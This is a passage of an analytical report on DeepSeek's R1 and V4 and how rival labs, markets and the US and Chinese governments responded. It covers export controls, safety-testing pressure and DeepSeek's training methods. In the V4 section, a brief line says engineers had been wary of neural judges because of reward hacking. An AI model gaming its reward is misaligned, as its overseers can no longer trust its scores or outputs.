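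Because a hedge fund had financed DeepSeek, some people suspected the fund of arranging the crash. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, called the $5 million cost "bogus." According to TBPN Digest (2025), he argued that a Chinese hedge fund had planted the figure to slow American investment, hide sanctions evasion and profit from short positions in Nvidia, which make money when its share price falls.

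Luckey's theory matters for the profit explanation because a large bet placed before the release would be independent evidence that Liang expected to make money from the release.

The most specific version appeared in Minevich's City AM opinion piece, *Is Deepseek more an attack on Wall Street than an AI innovation?*, which repeated claims from unnamed social-media accounts that High-Flyer had used $600 million to $800 million to bet against American shares and could have made $6 billion to $8 billion in a day. An ordinary $800 million short position in Nvidia would have made about $136 million. To make $8 billion, High-Flyer would have needed options that paid ten times what they cost. Some options can pay that much, but the profit would have been about as large as all the assets the fund managed, around 60 billion yuan according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow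 of a hedge fund*.

Neither Luckey nor Minevich produced a trading record or a named witness, and none has come to light since. Zafar reports in *NVIDIA Might Have Been A Short Seller Victim During DeepSeek Selloff* that the fund manager Louis Navellier also speculated that short sellers had driven down Nvidia, but even if he was right, that would not identify them.

The timing also fits the theory badly. A fund planning to profit from a panic would be unlikely to publish its alarming number the day after Christmas, a month before investors reacted. High-Flyer had also given up its hedged client products in 2024, though its owners could still have traded with their own money. Because High-Flyer held Chinese shares, it could have gained from the rally in China without a secret bet.

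### OpenAI

On the evening of January 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive for its price and said a new competitor was "invigorating." He promised much better models and added "we will pull up some releases," according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). The remark about releases sounds like the first mark of racing, which is that a lab moves its release dates because of a rival.

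OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3-mini four days later, on January 31, but it had planned the release before R1 came out. It had unveiled the o3 family in December, and on January 17 Altman had said that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks. On February 2 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and it may have brought that release forward. OpenAI had promised to hurry, but it didn't publish its earlier schedule, so it's hard to tell whether it released anything early.

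DeepSeek had a clearer effect on how much reasoning OpenAI showed its users. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on January 31, Altman said that OpenAI would soon show more of its models' reasoning and credited R1 with changing the company's view. OpenAI began showing more detail for o3-mini on February 6, but still only in summary, because it worried that competitors would train on the full text. In a podcast released on February 11, Altman said that DeepSeek's visible reasoning had appealed to users but was not a research breakthrough, KrASIA reported.

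Altman also said in the Reddit session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that open source wasn't its highest priority, according to AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He expected OpenAI to keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

OpenAI hadn't published the weights of a major language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It announced plans for a new one on March 31, 2025, then postponed the release in June. Altman postponed it again in July, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because weights can't be withdrawn once they are published. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that month that competition from Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's, had influenced the decision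 to release them.

DeepSeek probably helped change OpenAI's mind about open weights, although Altman said it wasn't the only reason. It is hard to call this racing, because OpenAI took more than six months after R1 to publish its open-weight models and used part of that time for checks that a hurried company might have skipped.

### Meta and Google

Meta had more reason than OpenAI to feel threatened, because its Llama models had been the best-known open-weight family. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) named Meta among the companies DeepSeek had alarmed. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had set up several groups of engineers to study how DeepSeek cut its costs and what data it used.

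On January 24, before the market fell, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, mostly on data centers and other infrastructure. He kept to the plan on an earnings call five days later, saying it was too early to tell what DeepSeek meant for spending. He also argued that the world would settle on an open-source standard and that it should be American, which gave a patriotic reason for the open-source policy Meta had followed since 2023.

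Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts. DeepSeek may have influenced that choice, but other labs used the method too. Three months later, despite DeepSeek's success with open models, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which of its most advanced models it released openly.

Google changed least. In December 2024, a month before R1, it had released an experimental reasoning model with visible thoughts. In early February Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised DeepSeek's work but said it contained no new scientific advance. In May Google began to replace the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries, moving away from the visible reasoning that users liked in R1.

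Alphabet's larger budget could still be the second mark of racing, since Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also spending tens of billions of dollars and the four companies may have been matching one another. DeepSeek is an unlikely cause, because a company that wanted only to keep up with R1 could have studied DeepSeek's paper and spent less.

### Chinese rivals and open weights

Chinese companies could study the same models and had a more direct reason to respond, since DeepSeek was taking attention and users in their own market. The common claim that R1 turned Chinese AI companies towards open weights is true of Baidu, partly true of Moonshot and mostly untrue of Alibaba.

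Alibaba had been publishing weights for its Qwen models since 2023 and had released an open reasoning model in November 2024. DeepSeek had built some of R1's small versions on Qwen. DeepSeek's success may have affected the timing of Alibaba's next release. On January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, Alibaba announced Qwen2.5-Max, whose weights it kept private, and claimed that it beat V3. A release on the biggest holiday of the year suggests hurry, though Alibaba could have finished the model at about that time anyway. In February it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

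Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. It published a technical paper but no weights, and R1 got nearly all the attention. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 with open weights and a modified version of V3's design. Reusing that design made engineering sense, and releasing the weights gave a small company a way to regain attention. Seeking attention would fit the prestige explanation, but the attention would also help Moonshot find customers and recruit engineers.

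Baidu reversed its position on open models more clearly than any other company. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. On February 13, 2025, Baidu said it would make its chatbot free from April, and a day later it promised to open the next generation of its Ernie models from June 30, which it did on schedule. Li told investors in February that DeepSeek had shown how much publishing a company's best models could increase their adoption. Baidu also sold cloud computing, so wider use of Ernie could bring it revenue even if the models were free.

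Baidu therefore copied DeepSeek's openness for a reason that Liang had played down, much as larger companies had followed its prices in 2024.

### The argument over chips

Andreessen's comparison of R1 with Sputnik was memorable but poor. The Soviet state built Sputnik in secret, whereas a private fund paid for R1 and DeepSeek gave it away with a paper explaining how it worked. In another post, Andreessen called R1 "a profound gift to the world". Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call" for American industry and also said it could be a positive development.

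Trump discussed DeepSeek and chip exports with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on January 31, according to reports cited by the Taiwan FactCheck Center. The White House and FBI were looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third parties in Singapore, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Straight Arrow News' *DeepSeek faces federal investigation over how it got its AI chips*.

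With R1, a Chinese lab had come close to the best American models despite the export controls. One could conclude that the controls had failed, or even that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. In outline, his argument was:

1. Companies put savings from efficiency into better models, so having more chips remains an advantage.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027.
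3. Several American companies would have that many chips. China could get them only if the controls were weak, because its own chips wouldn't be competitive soon.
4. If China did get them, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might turn more of it to military use. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a time, and might use AI to extend the lead.

He wasn't troubled by DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000 chips. He thought a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's inventions, since he believed the lab's resources weren't much smaller than those of American labs.

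The first step is strong, and DeepSeek's openness strengthens it, because any method DeepSeek publishes is also available to an American lab with many times as many chips. Liang would probably have agreed that chips are valuable, since he had named the export ban as DeepSeek's main problem in 2024.

The claim about smuggling has held up less well. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, senators opposing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China cite a July 2025 Financial Times report that smugglers had brought $1 billion of Nvidia's chips into the country. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips worth billions. Those sums are still far below what Amodei thought decisive, but they are more than he said would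 be easy to hide.

DeepSeek also benefited from legal sales. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800 chips. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he based this on records the committee had obtained. If he was right, DeepSeek's efficiency came partly from an American supplier's ordinary customer support, and chip scarcity explains less of it.

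Amodei acknowledged that he had already argued for strict controls a few weeks before DeepSeek gave him a new occasion to do so. His company would benefit if a cheap competitor had fewer chips. His argument is also plainly a national one, and his remedy wouldn't end the race, because several American companies would still be competing with each other. He didn't suggest in the essay that they use their lead over China to slow down.

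The government followed neither side consistently. In April 2025 it required licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China and that Amodei wanted to ban. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200. Loosening the controls within the year suggests that the government did not treat DeepSeek as a new Sputnik.

### Lobbying, the Action Plan and app bans

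On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, in which it called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and cited it as evidence that America's lead was narrowing. OpenAI asked the government to protect AI companies from differing state laws and to preserve their right to train on copyrighted material. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and American developers couldn't.

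OpenAI had wanted most of this before DeepSeek drew attention in Washington. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023, and OpenAI had opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024. Its description of DeepSeek also went well beyond the public record, which shows that High-Flyer funded the lab and Liang controlled it. A bipartisan House committee on China went further in April, calling DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and alleging significant ties to government interests, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The rules OpenAI asked for would have helped it against authors and state governments even without DeepSeek, though it may also have sincerely feared Chinese competition.

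Work on the White House's AI action plan had also begun before the crash. On January 20, the day R1 came out, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety, and three days later he ordered his staff to write the plan within 180 days. The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23. It called for less regulation, faster building of data centers, exports of American AI and stricter enforcement of chip controls.

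DeepSeek's influence is easiest to see in the support for open models in America's AI Action Plan. The plan urged the government to encourage American open-source and open-weight AI, on the grounds that such models could become global standards and had strategic value. It also told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. R1 had made both concerns more urgent, though Meta and Andreessen's firm had been lobbying for open models since well before 2025.

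Bans on DeepSeek's app had a narrower purpose. Governments worried mainly about privacy and security, since the app sent users' data to servers in China. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the app on January 30, Texas banned it from state government devices the next day, and Australia removed it from federal government devices on February 4. South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February and restored them in April. These bans could protect officials' messages, but they did nothing to slow DeepSeek's research or keep its model out of the United States. Microsoft put R1 on its cloud service on January 29, the day its CEO, Satya Nadella, called DeepSeek's success "all good news," according to Dyos (2025), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is ‘all good news’*.

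### How much of this was a coordination trap

Most of these responses don't fit a coordination trap. Showing more of a model's reasoning, making a chatbot free and publishing weights to win users are ordinary ways to compete, and a lab can do any of them without believing that AI is dangerous. Altman's remark that competition was "invigorating" also doesn't suggest that he wanted a general pause.

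The best evidence of a trap is a change OpenAI made in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it tests models for dangerous abilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Even with those conditions, the rule made OpenAI's caution depend on that of its rivals.

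That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. This would be the third mark of racing, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and the report didn't show that competition from DeepSeek had caused the shorter testing.

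DeepSeek may have added to that pressure by narrowing OpenAI's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more risks when it knows that the runner-up is close. But OpenAI delayed its open-weight models for more safety tests, even though Chinese competition had helped persuade it to release them.

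## The Chinese state and DeepSeek, 2025 and 2026

The public record shows little government involvement in DeepSeek before it released R1 and a great deal afterwards. OpenAI called the lab "state-controlled" less than two months after the release. If the government had controlled DeepSeek from the start, the national explanation would account for much of the lab's speed.

### What the state gave before R1

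The best-documented benefit is a tax status. In December 2023 Zhejiang province listed the Ningbo High-Flyer partnership as a National High-tech Enterprise, according to *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (Yam and Ha, 2025), an investigation for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. Companies with this status usually pay 15 percent tax on profits instead of 25 percent and can get research subsidies. Yam and Ha took the listing as a sign that the government supported DeepSeek "at the highest level." But roughly 400,000 Chinese companies had the same status, so it's weak evidence of high-level support for any one of them.

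Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, makes a stronger case for state steering, but it relies partly on a wrong date. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Lawfare puts the meeting in early 2024, before V2, when officials would have been honoring a lab that few people had heard of.

Local government helped less directly. The Diplomat (2025) argues that Hangzhou incubated DeepSeek by building up its universities and offering start-ups cheap land, low rents and tax breaks. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) likewise places DeepSeek and High-Flyer in a heavily subsidized "innovation corridor." But The Diplomat doesn't identify any grant to DeepSeek, and it notes that the lab's district has tens of thousands of technology start-ups. Local conditions may have helped DeepSeek get started, but they can't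 explain why it did so much better than its neighbors.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China made much stronger claims. Its chairman called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), a press release that misspelled Liang's name. El Cronista reported that China's embassy called the committee's claims unfounded and that Nvidia said its sales to DeepSeek had followed the export rules.

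| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| High-Flyer had a favorable tax status | Documented from December 2023, but very common |
| DeepSeek benefited from local subsidies | Documented for the district; no known grant to DeepSeek |
| The Communist Party has links to DeepSeek's owner, and the lab follows "Xi Jinping Thought" | Congressional allegation, based partly on official guidance for the Hangzhou corridor and on military research by one of Liang's university teachers |
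| DeepSeek's app passes Americans' data to the Party | DeepSeek acknowledges storing data in China, where the law can compel companies to share it; the committee offered no example of the Party receiving any |
| DeepSeek used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of them restricted | An outside estimate that the committee repeated |

The committee traced the lab's initial funding, which it put at $420 million, to High-Flyer, and did not allege any payment from the state.

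On January 28, 2025, during the Lunar New Year holiday, the Communist Party's publicity department in Zhejiang published a commentary on DeepSeek, which appears in English in Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025). The department called DeepSeek a "dark horse," praised its young staff and open models, and mentioned its work with Tencent Cloud and with Sugon, a computer maker that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But it didn't use the opportunity to claim that the province had founded, funded or directed the lab.

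China's national government published an ambitious AI plan in 2017. According to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*, when ChatGPT appeared five years later, Chinese commentators asked why the plan hadn't produced such breakthroughs in China. A private hedge fund then financed DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that came closest to producing one.

### Two invitations to Beijing

Around noon on January 20, 2025, Liang had DeepSeek release R1. He then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, to comment on Li Qiang's draft of the government's annual work report. According to Geopolitechs, he was the only guest from a company building large language models. The others included bank executives, a university's party secretary and a champion gymnast. Zhao (2025) reported in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, for the state broadcaster CGTN, that state television showed Liang speaking.

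The government must have invited him before R1 came out, so officials had already noticed DeepSeek, perhaps because of V3 or R1's November preview. Li had also visited the Hangzhou corridor at the end of 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons*.

A release timed for an official occasion is one sign that would fit the national explanation. Liang may well have wanted to go into the meeting with a new model to show. That could explain why DeepSeek released R1 on that day, but not why the lab had got that far, because the training was already over.

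On February 17 Liang attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held with private entrepreneurs, including Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Liang wasn't one of the six guests who gave speeches, but his presence signaled to officials across the country that DeepSeek was in favor.

Many of them had already begun to use its models. In early February the industry ministry announced that China's three big state telecom operators had all connected to DeepSeek. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's models to help with government paperwork. State oil and power companies also adopted the models.

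This brought DeepSeek less money than one might expect, because under the MIT license an agency that runs the model on its own computers owes DeepSeek nothing. ChinaTalk considers much of the wave a fad, though some business customers stayed and presumably paid for the API. R1's open weights also made it easy for officials to embrace a lab they had not built, since they could use the model without negotiating a contract and keep their data on their own machines.

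### Passports and investors

The restrictions followed within weeks. In March 2025, The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had restricted some researchers' foreign travel. Two other people said Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. High-Flyer was holding employees' passports, according to ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*.

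It was unclear at first whether DeepSeek or the authorities had ordered the travel limits, The Decoder noted. By May 2026, government agencies were requiring important AI staff at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get official approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives the formal reason that these people might know state or commercial secrets. Rules that took effect in July also restricted companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

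The government could let DeepSeek give away its models and publish its methods and still have reason to guard its staff. Liang had said in 2024 that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. Researchers know which experiments failed and what the lab will try next, and a foreign rival could hire them.

Investor screening also spread to other labs. In late April 2026 China's main economic planning agency told Moonshot AI, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American money without permission, according to *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, had alarmed officials. In January 2025 the United States had already barred its own investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies.

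*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has alternated between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on how strong the leadership thinks the country is. Officials promoted DeepSeek and tightened control over it at the same time.

### Nvidia for training, Huawei for answers

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had also encouraged DeepSeek, after R1's release, to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek kept running into technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users). The newspaper's sources said these problems helped delay the model.

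Training is much harder to move to new chips than inference is. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, constantly exchanging results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Small errors in arithmetic can also build up over a long run. For inference, a much smaller group of chips can run one copy of the model, and a fault usually ruins only a few answers.

In 2026 Liang was still only cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, according to ChinaTalk's analysis of leaked minutes from a meeting with investors. Investors asked more questions about this than about anything else. His caution suggests DeepSeek trained its V4 generation mostly on Nvidia's chips, though it was also adapting its models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

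Besides the hardware, the main obstacle was software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and code that uses it directly won't run on Huawei chips, so Huawei's customers had to rewrite and tune a lot of code before they could use the chips well.

DeepSeek published much of its own work on this problem in three steps:

- On September 30, 2026, it released programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei's help. It also promoted TileLang, a programming language for AI chips from different makers, and said that such a language was the first step towards "independent, self-controlled" software, as reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).
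- On October 20 it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).
- On December 1 it added the code with which it runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips. The system was already handling substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

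DeepSeek also published a comparison with an unnamed rival, probably an Nvidia chip, alongside the December release. The figures in the table come from a Hungarian report, HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026).

| Measure | Ascend | Unnamed rival | Ascend as a share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per card, reading input | 26.03K | 77.74K | 33% |
| Throughput per card, writing output | 7.409K | 17.84K | 42% |
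| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 135% (slower) |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

DeepSeek ran the model on a "supernode" of 128 linked Ascend cards. At these rates, all 128 would do the work of about 43 of the rival's cards when processing input and 53 when generating output. Caching also explains much of the short wait for the first token. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of its input. If that rate applied to an average request, the chips had only about 2,700 new tokens to process.

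This is strong evidence both that DeepSeek can serve customers on Chinese chips and that it would choose non-Chinese ones if it could buy as many as it wanted. Liang told investors on a call in November that Huawei was about two years behind, HardverFokusz.hu reported.

China's state press concentrated on the first point. DeepSeek said the release would help more teams use domestic chips, and shares in companies connected with Huawei's computing business rose the next day, the state-run Global Times reported (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). But two of those stocks had risen by the daily limit for the fifth day in a row, so the rally had begun before the announcement.

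### Liang's private account

The leaked minutes circulated in July 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them, and Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg hadn't verified them. If they are accurate, Liang was more patriotic in private than in his early interviews, and more candid about how much he needed American hardware.

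According to ChinaTalk, Liang spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing how China would escape its dependence on foreign chips. He said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it had sold to larger internet companies. DeepSeek's own comparison implies that these would do the work of roughly 5,400 to 6,600 of a rival's cards. He thought the larger companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." He bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

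That purchase is better evidence of national feeling than anything Liang said in 2024, because it cost money. But he also had practical reasons for it, since helping Huawei would please the government and give DeepSeek another supplier if Nvidia's chips became harder to get.

Liang made his best-known remark when asked whether DeepSeek could learn from an organization such as Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly. He replied that Bell Labs didn't have to make money but DeepSeek did, because "the government won't give me a single cent," in Momentum Works' translation. He was explaining to investors why he took business customers seriously, so he had a reason to exaggerate. A state AI fund also invested in that financing, but it received shares in return, so the money wasn't a grant. Liang seems to have meant that nobody would rescue DeepSeek if it ran out of money.

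Liang's remarks about American chips supported the case for US export controls and undercut the Chinese government's message that foreign restrictions couldn't stop Chinese technology. Zhejiang's publicity officials had used DeepSeek to illustrate that message, but Liang said that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and attributed differences in talent, models and applications to computing power.

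"Noncompliant chips" presumably meant chips that American rules barred DeepSeek from buying. Mentioning them could expose its suppliers to prosecution while Washington was already investigating smuggling. It also suggested that the country's most admired AI lab preferred Nvidia at a time when officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. By describing his Huawei order as support for an industry, Liang implied that he wouldn't have bought so many Huawei chips on their merits.

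According to the minutes, however, DeepSeek considered Huawei's newest large system comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and expected most of the software problems to disappear within a year. The December figures make that hard to believe for individual cards, though a larger group of Huawei cards could match a smaller group of Nvidia's. Liang said the main limit was how many chips Huawei could make.

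### Did the state set the pace?

The order of events suggests that the state embraced DeepSeek's success but didn't create it. High-Flyer paid for the lab's work up to and including R1. Liang's first known meeting with a national leader was on the day DeepSeek released R1. The ministries, cities and state companies became involved after that, and the travel limits, investor screening and state investment came later still.

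Government expectations do little to explain Liang's pace, even if a Chinese company doesn't need written orders. He knew that the government wanted advanced AI, but dozens of Chinese companies faced the same expectations. Liang complained to investors that China had far too many companies building models, which wasted resources by spreading them too thin. He expected competition to reduce the number to three or four. A state closely directing the race would presumably have reduced it already.

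After R1 the government affected DeepSeek's pace, but the clearest example is a delay. If the Financial Times report is right, officials encouraged the lab to use chips that weren't yet good enough, which delayed its next model. They seem to have cared more about making China independent of Nvidia than about getting that model out quickly. That is still a national motive, though not the one people usually have in mind when they describe a government pushing its labs to race.

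Liang's own wish to help his country is harder to rule out as a cause, because he could have acted on it without any official's involvement. But DeepSeek could have used the money and engineers it puts into supporting Huawei to catch up with OpenAI.

### What the export controls changed

American export controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI by limiting its compute, and Liang's figures suggest that they did. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equal to only about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most of it had arrived in the previous two months. Liang claimed results comparable to the American leaders' with about a twentieth of their computing power, but he also said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as their largest.

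The controls also gave private Chinese companies a reason to want what their government wanted. MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that the restrictions made chips the most important layer for China to develop at home. A lab that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had little reason to spend months getting Huawei's chips to work. DeepSeek did that work and published the code, which made Huawei's chips easier for every other Chinese lab to use. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had correctly warned in 2025 that restricting DeepSeek further would "boost" Huawei.

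The controls alone did not create the alignment. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions, and officials had their own reasons to embrace a famous Chinese lab. The controls mostly changed the incentives of people like Liang, for whom buying Chinese chips had been a patriotic choice and now also protected against losing access to American ones.

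Relaxing US export controls might not reverse this. Washington agreed in July 2025 to let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume. Within weeks, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and begun to discourage companies from buying it. DeepSeek would probably still buy more Nvidia chips if it could, but both the US and Chinese governments now have to allow it.

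## Release pace and safety testing from R1 to V4

DeepSeek released V3 less than eight months after V2, but took 16 months to produce V4. In between, it refined its existing design. V3.1, V3.2 and both versions of R1 all used V3's architecture, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released several new flagship models in that time.

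The table lists DeepSeek's main releases alongside some of its rivals'. The DeepSeek dates come from the company's list, DeepSeek (2026), except July 31, which comes from the model's name, V4-Flash-0731.

| Date | DeepSeek | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | R1 | Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 (same day); OpenAI's o3-mini (January 31) |
| March 25, 2025 | V3-0324, an update | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (same day) |
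| May 28, 2025 | R1-0528, an update | OpenAI's o3 (April 16); Alibaba's Qwen3 (late April); Anthropic's Claude 4 (May 22) |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 11); OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 7) |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (same day) |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 18); Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24) |
| April 24, 2026 | V4 preview | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (about two months earlier); Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 (already out) |
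| July 31 and August 13, 2026 | V4-Flash-0731; full release of V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 (out at about the same time) |
| September 10 and October 17, 2026 | V4.1-Flash; an update | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (out by September 10) |

Some of DeepSeek's releases fell on the same day as a rival's, but so many companies release models that a few dates are bound to coincide. If rivals released 30 notable models a year at random times, about 70 percent of DeepSeek's releases would fall within a week of one by chance. The 16-month wait for V4 is better evidence of how DeepSeek times its releases, because a lab that timed them around its rivals' would probably have released a model under that name much sooner.

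### The missing R2

The best evidence of haste concerns R2, R1's planned successor, which was never released. In February 2025, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in early May but now wanted it out as early as possible. Reuters cited people familiar with the company, who gave no specifics. If DeepSeek was hurrying because of its rivals, this was the first sign of racing.

In late May, DeepSeek released only an update of R1. The Information reported in June that Liang wasn't satisfied with R2's performance and that engineers were still working on it. It also said a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips in China could make the model hard for customers to run. In August the Financial Times blamed the delay on a failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips and on slow data labeling.

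DeepSeek may also have stopped needing an R2. V3.1 could answer with or without long reasoning, so there was less need for a separate line of reasoning models. DeepSeek had never publicly promised a release date, so R2 was delayed only relative to a plan that anonymous sources described.

If The Information was right, Liang held back a model because it wasn't good enough, even though much of the industry was waiting for it. That is evidence against racing, at least in the sense of letting rivals determine the release date. It is little evidence of caution, though, since the reports mention performance, chips and data but no safety concern. A founder who cared about his reputation would also have been reluctant to follow R1 with a disappointing model.

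### How V4 works

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, which Gordon (2026) called "long-awaited" in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with ‘full support’*. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while the smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

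DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so by this estimate its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have needed more than five months to train V4-Pro at the same speed.

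Both models can take in a million tokens at once. Standard attention becomes very expensive at that length. DeepSeek's latent attention had made the stored record of each token smaller. V4 also stores fewer records, by alternating between two methods in most of its layers:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry. A small, cheap part of the model scores the entries for relevance, and V4-Pro uses only the best 1,024.
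- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

The model also keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves the details of the latest text. For a million-token text, compressed sparse attention leaves 250,000 entries to choose from, and heavily compressed attention leaves about 7,800. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs.

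DeepSeek then used R1's group method of reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and distilled them into one model. The combined model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists. For tasks that no program can check, the model itself grades answers against written criteria. The engineers had been wary of neural judges in R1 because of reward hacking, but they describe the new scoring as highly robust.

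During training, the engineers kept seeing sudden jumps in the model's error, which came back even after they restarted the run from an earlier point. They found two fixes that worked, though they said they didn't fully understand why. These problems and the size of the run could explain part of the 16 months, even if DeepSeek never decided to be patient.

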